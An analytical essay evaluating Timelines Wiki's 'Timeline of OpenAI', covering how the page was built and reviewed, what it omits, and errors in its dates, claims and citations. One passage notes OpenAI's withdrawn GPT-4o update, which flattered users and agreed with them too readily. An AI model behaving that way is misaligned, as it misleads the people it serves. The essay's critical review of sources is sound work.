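# The Timelines Wiki "Timeline of OpenAI" as a history of the lab

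## What is the Timeline of OpenAI, and how is it made?

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* is a free online chronology of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its entries run from October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed, to 31 March 2026. Every count below refers to the June 2026 copy, which has about 269,000 characters and 423 references.

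OpenAI has changed its legal form twice in that time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up and controlled OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment. On 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and appoints the board.

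Timelines Wiki, on Issa Rice's website, hosts chronologies of organisations, technologies and ideas. Its range extends beyond AI, and its list of pages to work on includes bicycle transportation and mobile telephony. Rice wrote the first version of the OpenAI page. A contributor identified only as Sebastian then expanded it greatly, and Vipul Naik reviewed it and suggested additions. The page also uses Rice and Naik as sources. It cites Rice's Org Watch database five times, and it cites Naik's database of donations for the $30 million that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, gave OpenAI in 2017. The same row lists two critics of the grant and adds "among others", with a footnote that leads to a comment by Naik.

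It is less clear who paid for the work. The page's closing notes link to funding information but don't include a payer or a sum. Naik is the most likely funder, because he pays for similar work. *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, one of the accounts he publishes of contract work done for him, lists 404.10 (presumably dollars) for coding, preliminary research and data entry since 2015. That account does not cover the timeline, however, so its cost remains unclear.

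### The parts of the page

The page's first section lists sample questions, most with instructions for finding the answer in the main table. The next, "Big picture", divides OpenAI's history into four periods, which are nonprofit research (2015–2018), scaling and commercialisation (2019–2021), mass adoption (2022–2023) and "institutional power and AGI governance" (from 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as people in every area. The summary by year has a paragraph for each year from 2015 to 2025. Six of those eleven paragraphs rely on a single web article, Sarah O'Neill's "The History of OpenAI", and the last three have no citations.

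The inclusion criteria come next, with a warning against drawing statistics from the rows, followed by the main table, which takes up most of the page. After the table come measures of public attention. Mentions of OpenAI on Google Scholar rose from 129 in 2015 to 95,200 in 2025 (counted up to 19 December), and charts show Google searches since 2020 and visits to OpenAI's Wikipedia article since 2015. The page ends with notes on who wrote it, what it still lacks, and how to update it. The suggested way to update it is to search *The New York Times* for "OpenAI" and read OpenAI's blog, checking whether other outlets covered each announcement.

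The row on Musk's exit from the board shows how the main table works. The first column gives the date, "2018 (February 20)", and the second a caption, "Elon Musk departs board", though in many other rows the second column gives a subject, such as "Reinforcement learning". The third column gives the event type, here "Team". The fourth describes the event in the present tense: Musk leaves, citing a potential conflict of interest with Tesla, the car company he runs, which is developing AI for self-driving. He remains a donor and adviser, and in later years criticises OpenAI, sues it and launches a rival company, xAI. A footnote links to an article in *The Verge* from 21 February 2018, accessed on 2 March 2018. The article can support the resignation and Musk's reason for it, but it predates the lawsuits and xAI, so a reader has to find the separate rows on those further down.

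Sorting the timeline by event type lets readers use it more like an index. For example, one sample question asks for important email exchanges among OpenAI's leaders, and sorting groups the 27 rows labelled "Team discussion": four from 2015, four from 2016, nine from 2017, seven from 2018, two from 2019 and one from 2022. The 2017 rows, the largest group, concern a long argument over money, structure and who would control the organisation.

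This works less well where editors have given similar events different labels. The instructions direct readers interested in OpenAI's software to "Product release", but o1, the reasoning model of September 2024, is labeled "Product launch". Events involving money are spread across even more labels. "Donation" has only two rows, one for a supercomputer from the chip maker Nvidia and one for the Open Philanthropy grant. Other sums are under "Funding", "Funding round" and "Financial", and Microsoft's $1 billion investment of 2019 is under "Partnership".

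### How the page grew

A bibliography entry for the page, Rice (2018), *Timeline of OpenAI*, dates it to 8 February 2018. The page was still small three months later. At 14:11 on 5 May 2018, an editor of Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) added a "Big picture" of two periods, the second of which read in full: "OpenAI is founded and begins producing research." An edit five minutes later to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) shows a table of at least 23 rows, most of them a sentence or two long. Some rows still included the editor's doubts, such as the aside "(and possibly others?)" in the row on OpenAI's victory over a professional player of the video game Dota 2.

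The opening line in that version called OpenAI a "non-profit safety-conscious artificial intelligence capabilities company". The current one calls it a research organisation made up of a nonprofit and a for-profit "Limited Partnership". That description is also out of date, since the table further down records the October 2025 conversion.

The event types were also unsettled. The 14:16 edit moved early warnings about AI by Musk and Altman from "Opinion" to "Background"; today they are under "Prelude". Musk's departure had no event type or row of its own. It was the last sentence of an entry about changes among OpenAI's donors and advisers, which also named new backers such as Jaan Tallinn and Gabe Newell. The present criteria exclude minor changes of donors and advisers, and only the part about Musk has survived. Cutting the rest broke a footnote that a neighbouring row reused from the old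 entry, and an error message now appears in its place.

For the years since, access dates give a rough idea of when editors added material. Several rows on the page in May 2018 had access dates of July 2017, before the page existed, so an editor probably copied them from an older timeline. Access dates also don't show whether editors later rewrote the surrounding text.

The row on the creation of OpenAI LP, for example, dates from the expansion of 2019–2020. An editor of Timelines Wiki described the new firm in two sentences, as a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit board's control, and cited two articles with access dates of 15 June 2019. Those are still the only citations, but the description has grown to several times its old length and now ends with a judgement on the board crisis of November 2023, in which the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman and then took him back. Articles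 from 2019 cannot support that judgement. The rewriting also removed the term "capped-profit", which described the company's most distinctive feature.

A further expansion, with access dates mostly between March and August 2023, added much of the table's coverage of 2021, 2022 and the first half of 2023. The next additions came from the founders' emails, a large body of which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had made public. Timelines Wiki cites a compilation of them on the online forum LessWrong 26 times, each in a different "Team discussion" row and always with the access date 23 December 2024. Before this, the page largely recorded what OpenAI and the press had announced. The emails added an inside view of the years from 2015 to 2019, but the page has almost nothing comparable for later years.

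The largest recent change added 59 citations with the access date 27 April 2026, about one in seven of those on the page, across 35 rows. Nineteen of the rows cover events from 2024 onwards, including GPT-5, the purchase of the hardware firm io and the restructuring of October 2025. The other sixteen fill gaps in earlier years, such as the transformer (the network design behind OpenAI's language models), GitHub Copilot (its coding assistant with GitHub) and the copyright suit by *The New York Times*. At least one of the new citations looks misplaced, since the row on OpenAI's $300 billion valuation cites a post titled "OpenAI and Elon Musk".

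Unlike Rice's brief notices, these rows are long and tend to end with a verdict on what the event meant. One row presents Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer as representing a funding model "that would define the competitive landscape for years afterward". Another 2020 row, on rival laboratories' doubts about scaling, ends in almost the same words. These verdicts give readers more guidance, but they are the editor's interpretation, and nothing in the layout separates them from the facts that the footnotes are there to support.

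### Naik's reviews

Reviewers leave comments on the timeline's talk page, *Talk:Timeline of OpenAI*, and editors tick off the ones they have dealt with. Vipul Naik posted a full review there on 1 July 2023, following the wiki's standard procedure. He commented on the page as a whole, then on single lines, and then compared it with Wikipedia's article on OpenAI and a chronology that he had ChatGPT write. He found most of the Wikipedia article's content in the timeline. ChatGPT's chronology had wrong dates and nothing that the wiki lacked, so he counted that test as passed. Vipul Naik (2023), in *Talk:Timeline of ChatGPT*, took the same steps with a sister page that September, but the ChatGPT comparison was useless because the free version's information stopped in September 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

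Both comparisons test whether the timeline is missing anything. Neither checks the dates or claims in the table against the sources cited in the footnotes, and nothing in the review suggests that Naik did this systematically.

His requests in July were modest, and the current page shows that editors acted on them. He wanted a row on Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, and the page now has one, with a citation accessed on 26 July 2023. He wanted the row on the ChatGPT Plus subscription to mention GPT-4, and the GPT-4 row now has a sentence linking the two. He also asked for the inclusion criteria to note how many research papers have no row. They now do, and they link to the talk page, which lists 53 removed rows, nearly all of them about papers. One of these rows has since returned to the main table, with a citation from the April 2026 batch. It covers the January 2020 paper on scaling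 laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power.

On 1 August 2023 Vipul Naik reread the page, confirmed the changes and made three more requests. He asked editors to use the present tense throughout and to expand the row on Dario Amodei, the research head who left in December 2020. He also asked them to add the founding of two organisations by people who left around then: Anthropic, Amodei's company, and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano started. All three requests are ticked. The Amodei row now names six colleagues who went to Anthropic, each with a citation accessed on 24 August 2023, and Anthropic has its own row. But the page mentions the Alignment Research Center only as a tester of GPT-4 in March 2023, without its founding or Christiano's role in it, so a tick doesn't always mean that editors fully met the request.

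Two short, partial reviews followed in the autumn of 2024. On 30 September, Vipul Naik pointed out that the page recorded Altman's dismissal but not his return, which he called "actively misleading". The row on Altman's return cites an article accessed the next day, 1 October. On 4 October, Naik asked for the page to include the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that OpenAI had pulled ahead by betting on scale, and the argument is now in the table.

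The other request of 30 September concerned Musk's departure. The departure row gave the conflict with Tesla as the reason, but in the row on xAI, dated 13 July 2023, Musk left over OpenAI's "profit-driven direction". Naik wanted the departure row to give both reasons, with the second as an explanation that emerged later. This request has no tick, and the row still gives only Tesla, though it mentions Musk's later criticism, lawsuits and new company. Adding the second reason would not have settled the matter, because a departure in protest at profit is hard to reconcile with the row for late 2017. In that row, which is based on OpenAI's own account of the dispute, the leadership and Musk decided together on a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority equity and control.

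The talk page has no review after 4 October 2024, and the last complete reading recorded there was on 1 August 2023. The 26 rows from the founders' emails, the 35 rows with citations from April 2026, and everything on 2025 and 2026 were added later. The talk page has no record of anyone other than their author checking them.

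## What does the timeline cover, and what does it leave out?

Of the main table's 283 rows, 109 cover 2016 to 2019, when OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory, and 92 cover 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The counts below are grouped by year and by the five most common kinds of event. "Product" combines the labels "Product release" (50 rows), "Product launch" (9) and "Product update" (9). The 99 rows outside these columns have more than 30 other labels.

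| Year | All rows | Product | Partnership | Research | Team discussion | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2017 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 2018 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 24 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 21 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
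| 2023 | 48 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 23 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 283 | 68 | 40 | 28 | 27 | 21 |

The inclusion criteria for "Timeline of OpenAI" call for most of OpenAI's blog posts, its product releases, its partnerships, and the arrival or departure of people who shaped its direction. They exclude a full record of staff changes and many of the research papers. According to the criteria, well-documented, easily found and clearly dated events appear more often than others, so readers shouldn't conclude from the timeline, for example, that "OpenAI pursued more partnerships in 2023 than in 2024". The table now lists more partnerships for 2024 (15) than for 2023 (12).

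The warning is justified. Of the 48 rows for 2023, 42 are dated before September, which fits the months when editors were adding most of that year's material. The "Research" column is even less reliable. Twenty-four of its 28 rows date from 2016 to 2019 and the last from January 2023, but OpenAI kept doing research after that. Labelling explains some of the drop, since a September 2024 study of reasoning in language models is under "Publication". But in 2019, "Product release" also included research results, such as activation atlases, a way of picturing what the neurons in a network respond to.

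### Releases and money

The product rows show OpenAI moving from games and robots to language. Most of the early software was for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI Gym, released in April 2016, gave researchers standard environments for testing these programs. Universe followed that December and let programs train on games, websites and ordinary applications, but OpenAI dropped it within about a year. OpenAI presented the first GPT model in June 2018 as a research result, without a name of its own. By 2022, all but one of the thirteen product rows concerned text or images. The other row was about a system that learned to play Minecraft from videos.

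Older rows often cover a product's faults better. The 2020 row on GPT-3 lists weaknesses that commentators had found, including bad arithmetic, trouble with multi-step reasoning, failure to recognize nonsense questions, and racist and sexist output. The August 2025 row on GPT-5 gives test scores, such as 94.6% on a mathematics competition, but mentions no weaknesses. The latest release with its own row is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. That row also covers GPT-5.2 and a coding version of it, so searching only the captions can miss a model.

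OpenAI's funding is easy to follow in outline in the timeline. In late 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to aim for $1 billion. In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project made a charitable grant of $30 million. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for the project's director, Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee safety and governance work. By then OpenAI's leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and the funding round of 31 March 2026 raised $122 billion, about 4,000 times the 2017 grant, at a valuation of $852 billion.

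Coverage of the intermediate steps is patchier. The table goes from a valuation of $20 billion in October 2022, which Musk complained about to Altman, to one of $157 billion two years later, with no row for the early 2024 deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion. The "Partnership" label also mixes money coming in with money going out. It covers both Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI's contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, so adding up the sums under it would give a meaningless total.

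### Safety work

The early safety rows explain methods. The June 2016 row on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five research problems about accidents and groups them by cause. A system may have the wrong objective, have one that takes too many resources to evaluate often, or behave badly while it is still learning. The paper's title appears only in a footnote. Another footnote links to Karnofsky's post about the paper, written nine months before the grant that put him on the board.

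Readers can follow learning from human preferences further through the timeline than any other method. In a June 2017 experiment, people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, and the program inferred what they wanted from their choices. It learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. In September 2021 OpenAI applied human feedback to a version of GPT-3 that summarised whole books by summarising sections and then combining the summaries. Human feedback was also used to train InstructGPT, released in February 2022, which followed instructions better than GPT-3 and produced less misinformation, although its ability to follow instructions could also help malicious users. ChatGPT, released that November, was a sibling model to InstructGPT. The timeline puts these four rows under three event types and doesn't link them, so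 readers have to work out for themselves that OpenAI's best-known product grew partly out of safety research.

The table covers a second method, debate, more briefly. In May 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in turn and that a human judge decide which gave the most true and useful information, so that people could supervise tasks too complicated for them to judge directly. They tested a small version in which the systems argued over images of handwritten digits with a simple classifier as the judge, and the classifier's accuracy improved significantly. A row from February 2019 covers a call for social scientists to run such experiments with people in place of the AI systems. The last row on debate, from February 2020, cites a progress report that Beth Barnes and Christiano published on LessWrong.

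The timeline also covers promises OpenAI made. In its April 2018 Charter, the lab said it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI. It also said it expected to publish less for safety reasons. Three of the row's five footnotes link to discussions on LessWrong, Reddit and Hacker News, where a reader can see what outsiders thought of the Charter that week.

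OpenAI soon tried publishing less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in May, August and November. By November it had found that people thought the model's text convincing and that such text was hard to detect, but it had seen no evidence of misuse. The table also includes an article by Connor Leahy, who argued that the field needed accepted safety norms before someone built something truly dangerous, and Karen Hao's critical report on OpenAI's secrecy, from February 2020. Musk responded to Hao's report by writing that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high".

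Later rows include much less outside criticism of OpenAI's technical plans. In August 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It planned to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than humans. The row on this plan has a single footnote and mentions limitations but names no critics. The wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* includes several responses to the same plan. Rob Bensinger, writing for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asked rival laboratories to publish their plans as well and invited readers to criticise OpenAI's. Akash Wasil and Søren Elverlin wrote assessments of the plan. *Timeline of AI safety* also cites Scott Alexander's critical reading of OpenAI's February 2023 essay on AGI. The OpenAI page covers the essay but includes no replies to it.

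The rows for 2023 are more about policy than method. In May OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and offered $1 million to ten teams for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. No later row covers what the teams produced. The table is more useful on regulation. In May Altman asked the US Senate for rules on AI, and in June *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI rules. The two events are only a few rows apart, so the contrast is easy to see.

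The safety rows for 2024 are mostly about people. OpenAI published the Model Spec, a draft of how its models should behave, on 8 May. Ilya Sutskever announced his departure six days later, and Jan Leike did the same on 17 May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, which the two had led and which worked on controlling AI far more capable than humans. No row for 2025 is mainly about safety. The closest is the April row on the reasoning model o3, which includes the testing organisation METR's finding that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

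### Events with no row

The Superalignment team first appears in the table when OpenAI dissolves it. *ai safety*, an online overview of the field, dates the team's launch to July 2023 and gives its terms as 20% of OpenAI's computing power and a goal of solving the alignment problem within four years. Without these terms, a reader cannot judge how large a commitment OpenAI gave up ten months later. None of the table's eight rows for July 2023 covers the launch, though one describes a scheme for hiring OpenAI experts through the freelancing site Upwork.

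The page also omits the introduction of two other safety institutions. It never mentions the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI published in December 2023. It mentions the board's Safety and Security Committee only when two new directors, Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter, join it in the summer of 2024. OpenAI had announced the committee that May, in a post listed in Gwern Branwen's link collection, *‘AI safety’ tag*.

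The page also omits the dispute over what departing staff could say. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a large amount of equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. After press coverage in May 2024, Altman announced a plan to change course and presented the agreements as an oversight. The OpenAI page names Kokotajlo only as one of several safety-minded people who left. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, asking for protection when they raise concerns about risks. Neither timeline has a row for the letter, the launch of Superalignment, or the Preparedness Framework.

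The timeline has no row for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, or for DALL-E 3, the image generator from September 2023, although seven rows cover the first two versions of DALL-E. A more serious omission is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The table has a "Product withdrawal" label, but the only row with that label covers the 2021 closure of Samantha, a customisable chatbot.

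The last missing event is the wrongful-death suit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their son, a teenager who had confided in it. The timeline's eight "Legal" rows, the latest from November 2024, cover four copyright suits by authors and publishers, two stages of Musk's case, a defamation suit and Altman's Senate testimony.

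### Why these events are missing

The list of removed rows on the talk page explains few of the omissions. Its entries run from May 2016 to January 2020, so it accounts for missing research papers from that period but for none of the events above, which all came later. Some entries are relevant to safety, including a post on a reinforcement learning system that went wrong because its reward was faulty, and a paper arguing that competition could make companies underinvest in safety. Four papers from 2016 appear both on this list and in the main table. The wiki's editors sometimes record deliberate exclusions. For example, *Talk:Timeline of Anthropic* lists that company's August 2025 settlement with authors as left out of the main timeline. OpenAI's talk page has no such note for any of the missing events.

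The inclusion criteria don't explain much of what is missing either. They cover most of OpenAI's blog posts, and OpenAI itself announced Superalignment, the Preparedness Framework, GPT-4.5 and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. They don't mention lawsuits or open letters, but the table includes plenty of lawsuits. The recommended way of updating the page includes reading OpenAI's blog, which would have turned up those four events, and searching *The New York Times*, which would have turned up the "Right to Warn" letter and the Raine suit. These steps might have missed the non-disparagement dispute, since Vox broke that story.

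The remaining possible explanation is how the editors worked. They may not have got to the Preparedness Framework, which falls in the thinly covered last months of 2023. This cannot explain all the omissions, because others fall in July 2023 and May 2024, which are among the fullest months in the table, and the editor who filled gaps in April 2026 added none of these events.

How easy an event is to find and summarise probably matters more. A partnership usually comes with a dated announcement, a stated purpose and a quotation from each side, which an editor can turn into a row in a few minutes. Eight of the fifteen partnerships for 2024 are with news or magazine publishers, and their descriptions are nearly interchangeable. Some keep the tone of a press release, such as the one in which OpenAI and News Corp aim to "set new standards for accuracy and integrity in the digital age". An editor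 has to read more to describe a testing policy or a dispute over contracts. Editors are less likely to have been protecting OpenAI, since they included its lobbying in Europe and the Kenyan workers whom a contractor paid under $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

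## Are its dates, claims and citations right?

Most of the timeline's major dates are right, and nearly every row has a source that readers can open. Its main faults are dates taken from late news coverage and statements that the footnotes don't support.

### What the page cites

Of the 423 references, 119 (28%) link to OpenAI's own website. Another 19 are research papers, 17 are threads on LessWrong, Reddit or Hacker News, four are Wikipedia pages and one is broken. The other 263 are mostly news reports, with some press releases, personal blogs, LinkedIn profiles and tweets. TechCrunch is the most cited news outlet, with 27 references. Some of the other outlets are obscure. For Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February 2025, the page cites Investopedia, the cryptocurrency site Coingape and a Turkish popular-science site, although Coingape's headline credits the story to *The Wall Street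 Journal*.

A company's own page is the best evidence of when it announced something, but weak evidence of how good the thing was. For example, the date in the row on GPT-2 (14 February 2019), the model's size and the amount of training text all match OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). But the row also repeats as fact OpenAI's claim that the model's text was of "unprecedented quality", and omits the faults listed in the same post. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

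The page does a lot to help readers check it. Every row but one has at least one citation, and many have two or more. Nearly all the citations have access dates, which matter because OpenAI edits its old posts. The GPT-2 post now includes an update from May 2019, and the post in which OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT now opens with a notice that the product has changed substantially. Readers can use an access date to work out which version an editor could have seen, but not to see that version, and only three of the 423 references link to an archived copy.

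A row can also look better supported than it is when its footnotes repeat a source. The row on the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019 has five citations, but three are to the same OpenAI post. The row on OpenAI's 2025 alliance with Nvidia cites one Nvidia post twice.

### Twelve important dates

Eight model releases and four funding announcements are a fair sample of the dates readers are most likely to look up. Four of the twelve dates can be checked against records outside the page. Those for GPT-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are right, and the one for InstructGPT is wrong. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) gives the same day for ChatGPT as the timeline. The programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement on his blog on 14 March 2023 (Willison (2023)), and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the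 release for *Fortune* that afternoon. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) came out four weeks before the timeline's date for InstructGPT.

| Event | Date in the timeline | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | OpenAI's post | Right |
| Microsoft's $1 billion | 22 July 2019 | Dated footnotes to both companies' posts | Probably right |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | Dated footnote to the paper | Probably right |
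| InstructGPT | 25 February 2022 | OpenAI's post of 27 January | 29 days late |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | HISTORY.com | Right |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Guzman and Willison | Right |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Dated footnote to OpenAI's post | Probably right |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | Undated footnotes, accessed four days later | Probably right |
| $6.6 billion round | 13 October 2024 | One undated footnote, accessed that day | 11 days late |
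| $300 billion valuation | 31 March 2025 | No footnote that supports it | Probably right |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Dated footnote to OpenAI's post | Probably right |
| $852 billion valuation | 31 March 2026 | Dated footnotes to OpenAI and CNBC | Probably right |

Readers can conclude from the footnotes only that a date in the timeline is probably right, because editors typed in the publication dates and some of them are wrong. For example, the row on the researcher Ian Goodfellow's arrival at OpenAI refers to a blog post "from this day", 31 March 2016, but the footnote dates the same post to 22 March 2017. Three other footnotes to OpenAI posts about earlier events also have dates of 20 or 22 March 2017. OpenAI probably moved or updated its blog that week, and an editor copied the new dates.

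A row with the right date may still contain other errors. According to the GPT-3 row, OpenAI released the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI put material about GPT-3 there, but not the model itself, and the next row describes outsiders using OpenAI's new models through a private test of its API, a paid connection for developers. The GPT-4 row ends with the claim that only ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use the model, but the article cited for this lists seven websites where people could use GPT-4 for free.

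### How dates go wrong

The timeline gives the wrong date for InstructGPT, 25 February 2022, probably because an editor used the date of the news article cited. OpenAI announced the models on 27 January, and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the same day that they were already the default on OpenAI's API. The research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), followed on 4 March. The row's only source is InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022), a news article from February, which the row follows closely.

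The row also lacks some content because it relies on the article. According to OpenAI, customers had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year before the models became the default, so early 2022 was not really their introduction. The people OpenAI hired to judge the results also preferred text from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to text from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This preference for a model more than 100 times smaller was perhaps the most striking result, but it is in neither InfoQ's article nor the timeline.

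Several other rows seem to have picked up their dates in similar ways:

- **The $6.6 billion round.** The timeline dates it to 13 October 2024, the day an editor accessed the only source, an article in *FinTech Magazine*. OpenAI had announced the round on 2 October.
- **SoftBank's $40 billion.** The row for 7 February 2025 also has the access date of its sources, and it describes an investment that SoftBank was still only expected to make. The same $40 billion appears again under 31 March, so a reader adding up OpenAI's funding could count it twice.
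- **Claude 2.** Anthropic released this chatbot on 11 July 2023, but the timeline has it appearing on 7 August, a day after the date of the article it cites.
- **The first Dota 2 victory.** The timeline dates OpenAI's win over a professional player to 12 August 2017, but one of the row's own footnotes is a *Business Insider* report of the win from 11 August.

The SoftBank date is too early, since OpenAI did not announce the funding until 31 March. The other three dates are late, as you would expect if editors dated events by their coverage. When a row relies on a single news report of something that has already happened, it is safest to treat its date as the latest possible one. For example, two rows from 2022, on editing text with GPT-3 and on the system that learned Minecraft from videos, have the same dates as the MarkTechPost articles they cite.

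The timeline dates Altman's dismissal a day late. An editor later added a row on OpenAI's November 2023 developer conference that repeats the mistake, placing the conference twelve days before the dismissal instead of eleven.

### Mistaken claims

The errors in this section come from rows that already looked doubtful, so they can't be used to estimate how often the timeline is wrong.

The most serious case is the row for 4 March 2021, "GPT-3 commercial licensing", which says OpenAI announced that it would start licensing GPT-3 to businesses. This probably never happened. The row's only footnote is to an OpenAI post titled "OpenAI API is now available with no waitlist", dated 4 March 2021. But the row for 18 November 2021 cites a post with a nearly identical title, along with a news report from that day on the end of the waiting list, so the March footnote looks like the November post with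 the wrong date. The March row also calls the announcement the first time OpenAI had directly commercialised a large language model, although the table has Microsoft taking an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Unless someone finds another source, the March row is best ignored.

The row for 13 August 2024 credits OpenAI with introducing SWE-bench, a test of whether AI models can fix real software problems. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere had published it in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of its problems, which human programmers had checked. The post that the row cites has "Verified" in its title.

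A month later, the row on o1 wrongly lists "Strawberry" as a standout model within the o1 family. Strawberry was OpenAI's code name for the project that became o1.

The July 2018 row wrongly describes OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, as skilfully manipulating a Rubik's Cube. At that stage the hand was turning a block. A removed row on the talk page describes the related paper, from 1 August 2018, as being about reorienting objects. That December, Altman was still telling Musk about plans for the hand to solve a cube, and in October 2019 OpenAI reported that it had. An editor may have introduced the mistake while responding to Vipul Naik's July 2023 review, which pointed out that Wikipedia used the name Dactyl for the Rubik's Cube work and that the timeline did not. The 2018 row now includes the name and a citation accessed on 28 July 2023.

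The row on GPT-5.1 gives late November 2025 as the release date of its successor, GPT-5.2, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The row's only source is a *Computerworld* article from 13 November, which is too early to have reported a release on either date.

The August 2025 row on GPT-5 wrongly describes two models that OpenAI let anyone download as its "first open release since GPT-2 in 2019". The timeline's own row for September 2022 covers Whisper, a speech recognition system whose code and model OpenAI made freely available. The claim would be right if limited to language models.

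Older rows have errors too. According to the row for 7 August 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat five of the world's top professionals, but only one of the four headlines cited there supports this. The others describe the human players as semi-professionals, former professionals or veterans. A December 2018 row covers CoinRun, a game for testing whether AI programs can apply what they have learned to new levels. It defines a training environment as "a type of educational setting that helps individuals acquire new skills". The editor took this definition, which is about training people, from a guide to software development.

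### Faulty citations

Some rows are probably correct but cite sources that can't confirm them. OpenAI did announce funding at a $300 billion valuation on 31 March 2025, but apart from the misplaced post about Musk, that row cites only an article about SoftBank's planned investment. An editor had accessed the article for another row on 7 February, more than seven weeks before OpenAI announced the round.

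Three rows for December 2024 cite articles with an access date of 19 November, more than two weeks before the events. The rows cover Altman's comments on AGI at a *New York Times* conference on 4 December, the partnership with the defence company Anduril on 5 December and the launch of the ChatGPT Pro subscription on 6 December. The two rows on lawsuits in November have the same access date, so the editor may have copied it from those. Timelines Wiki's access dates therefore don't always record when someone read the source, though this doesn't make the events doubtful.

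Other footnotes have titles that don't match their rows. The row for the February 2025 launch of OpenAI's "deep research" tool cites an article supposedly about OpenAI accusing a research agent of copying ChatGPT. One of the citations for CoinRun is an article about a different experiment, in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The footnote for Musk's expanded lawsuit of November 2024 has the title "BBC News Article" and no publication date, so the article will be hard to find if the link fails.

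The broken reference does little harm because its row, on malicious uses of AI, has four other references. Only the September 2023 row on OpenAI's Dublin office has no citation, so readers have to search for the source of details such as a plan to mentor young people through a local start-up programme.

### Judgements without sources

Older rows rarely end with a verdict like those in the April 2026 batch. For example, the May 2017 row on Roboschool, free software for simulating robots, only lists what the software can do.

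In some ways the newer rows have better citations. Of the 35 rows in the batch, 24 have two sources, often an OpenAI post and a news report, and many footnotes give a publication date as well as an access date. This makes the basic facts easier to check. The judgements are less well supported, because the sources often predate what they are cited to support.

The June 2022 row on LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers believed was sentient, ends by calling the controversy "a cultural context that contributes to the intensity of the response ChatGPT receives". This is plausible, but the only source is a *Washington Post* article from 11 June 2022, which can't be evidence for it because ChatGPT came out more than five months later.

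The row on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, makes claims that its only source can't support. It gives the final score, four games to one, and describes OpenAI's internal emails about competing with DeepMind. The source is a *Guardian* article from 12 March, three days before the match ended and years before the emails became public. Readers can find the emails through other rows.

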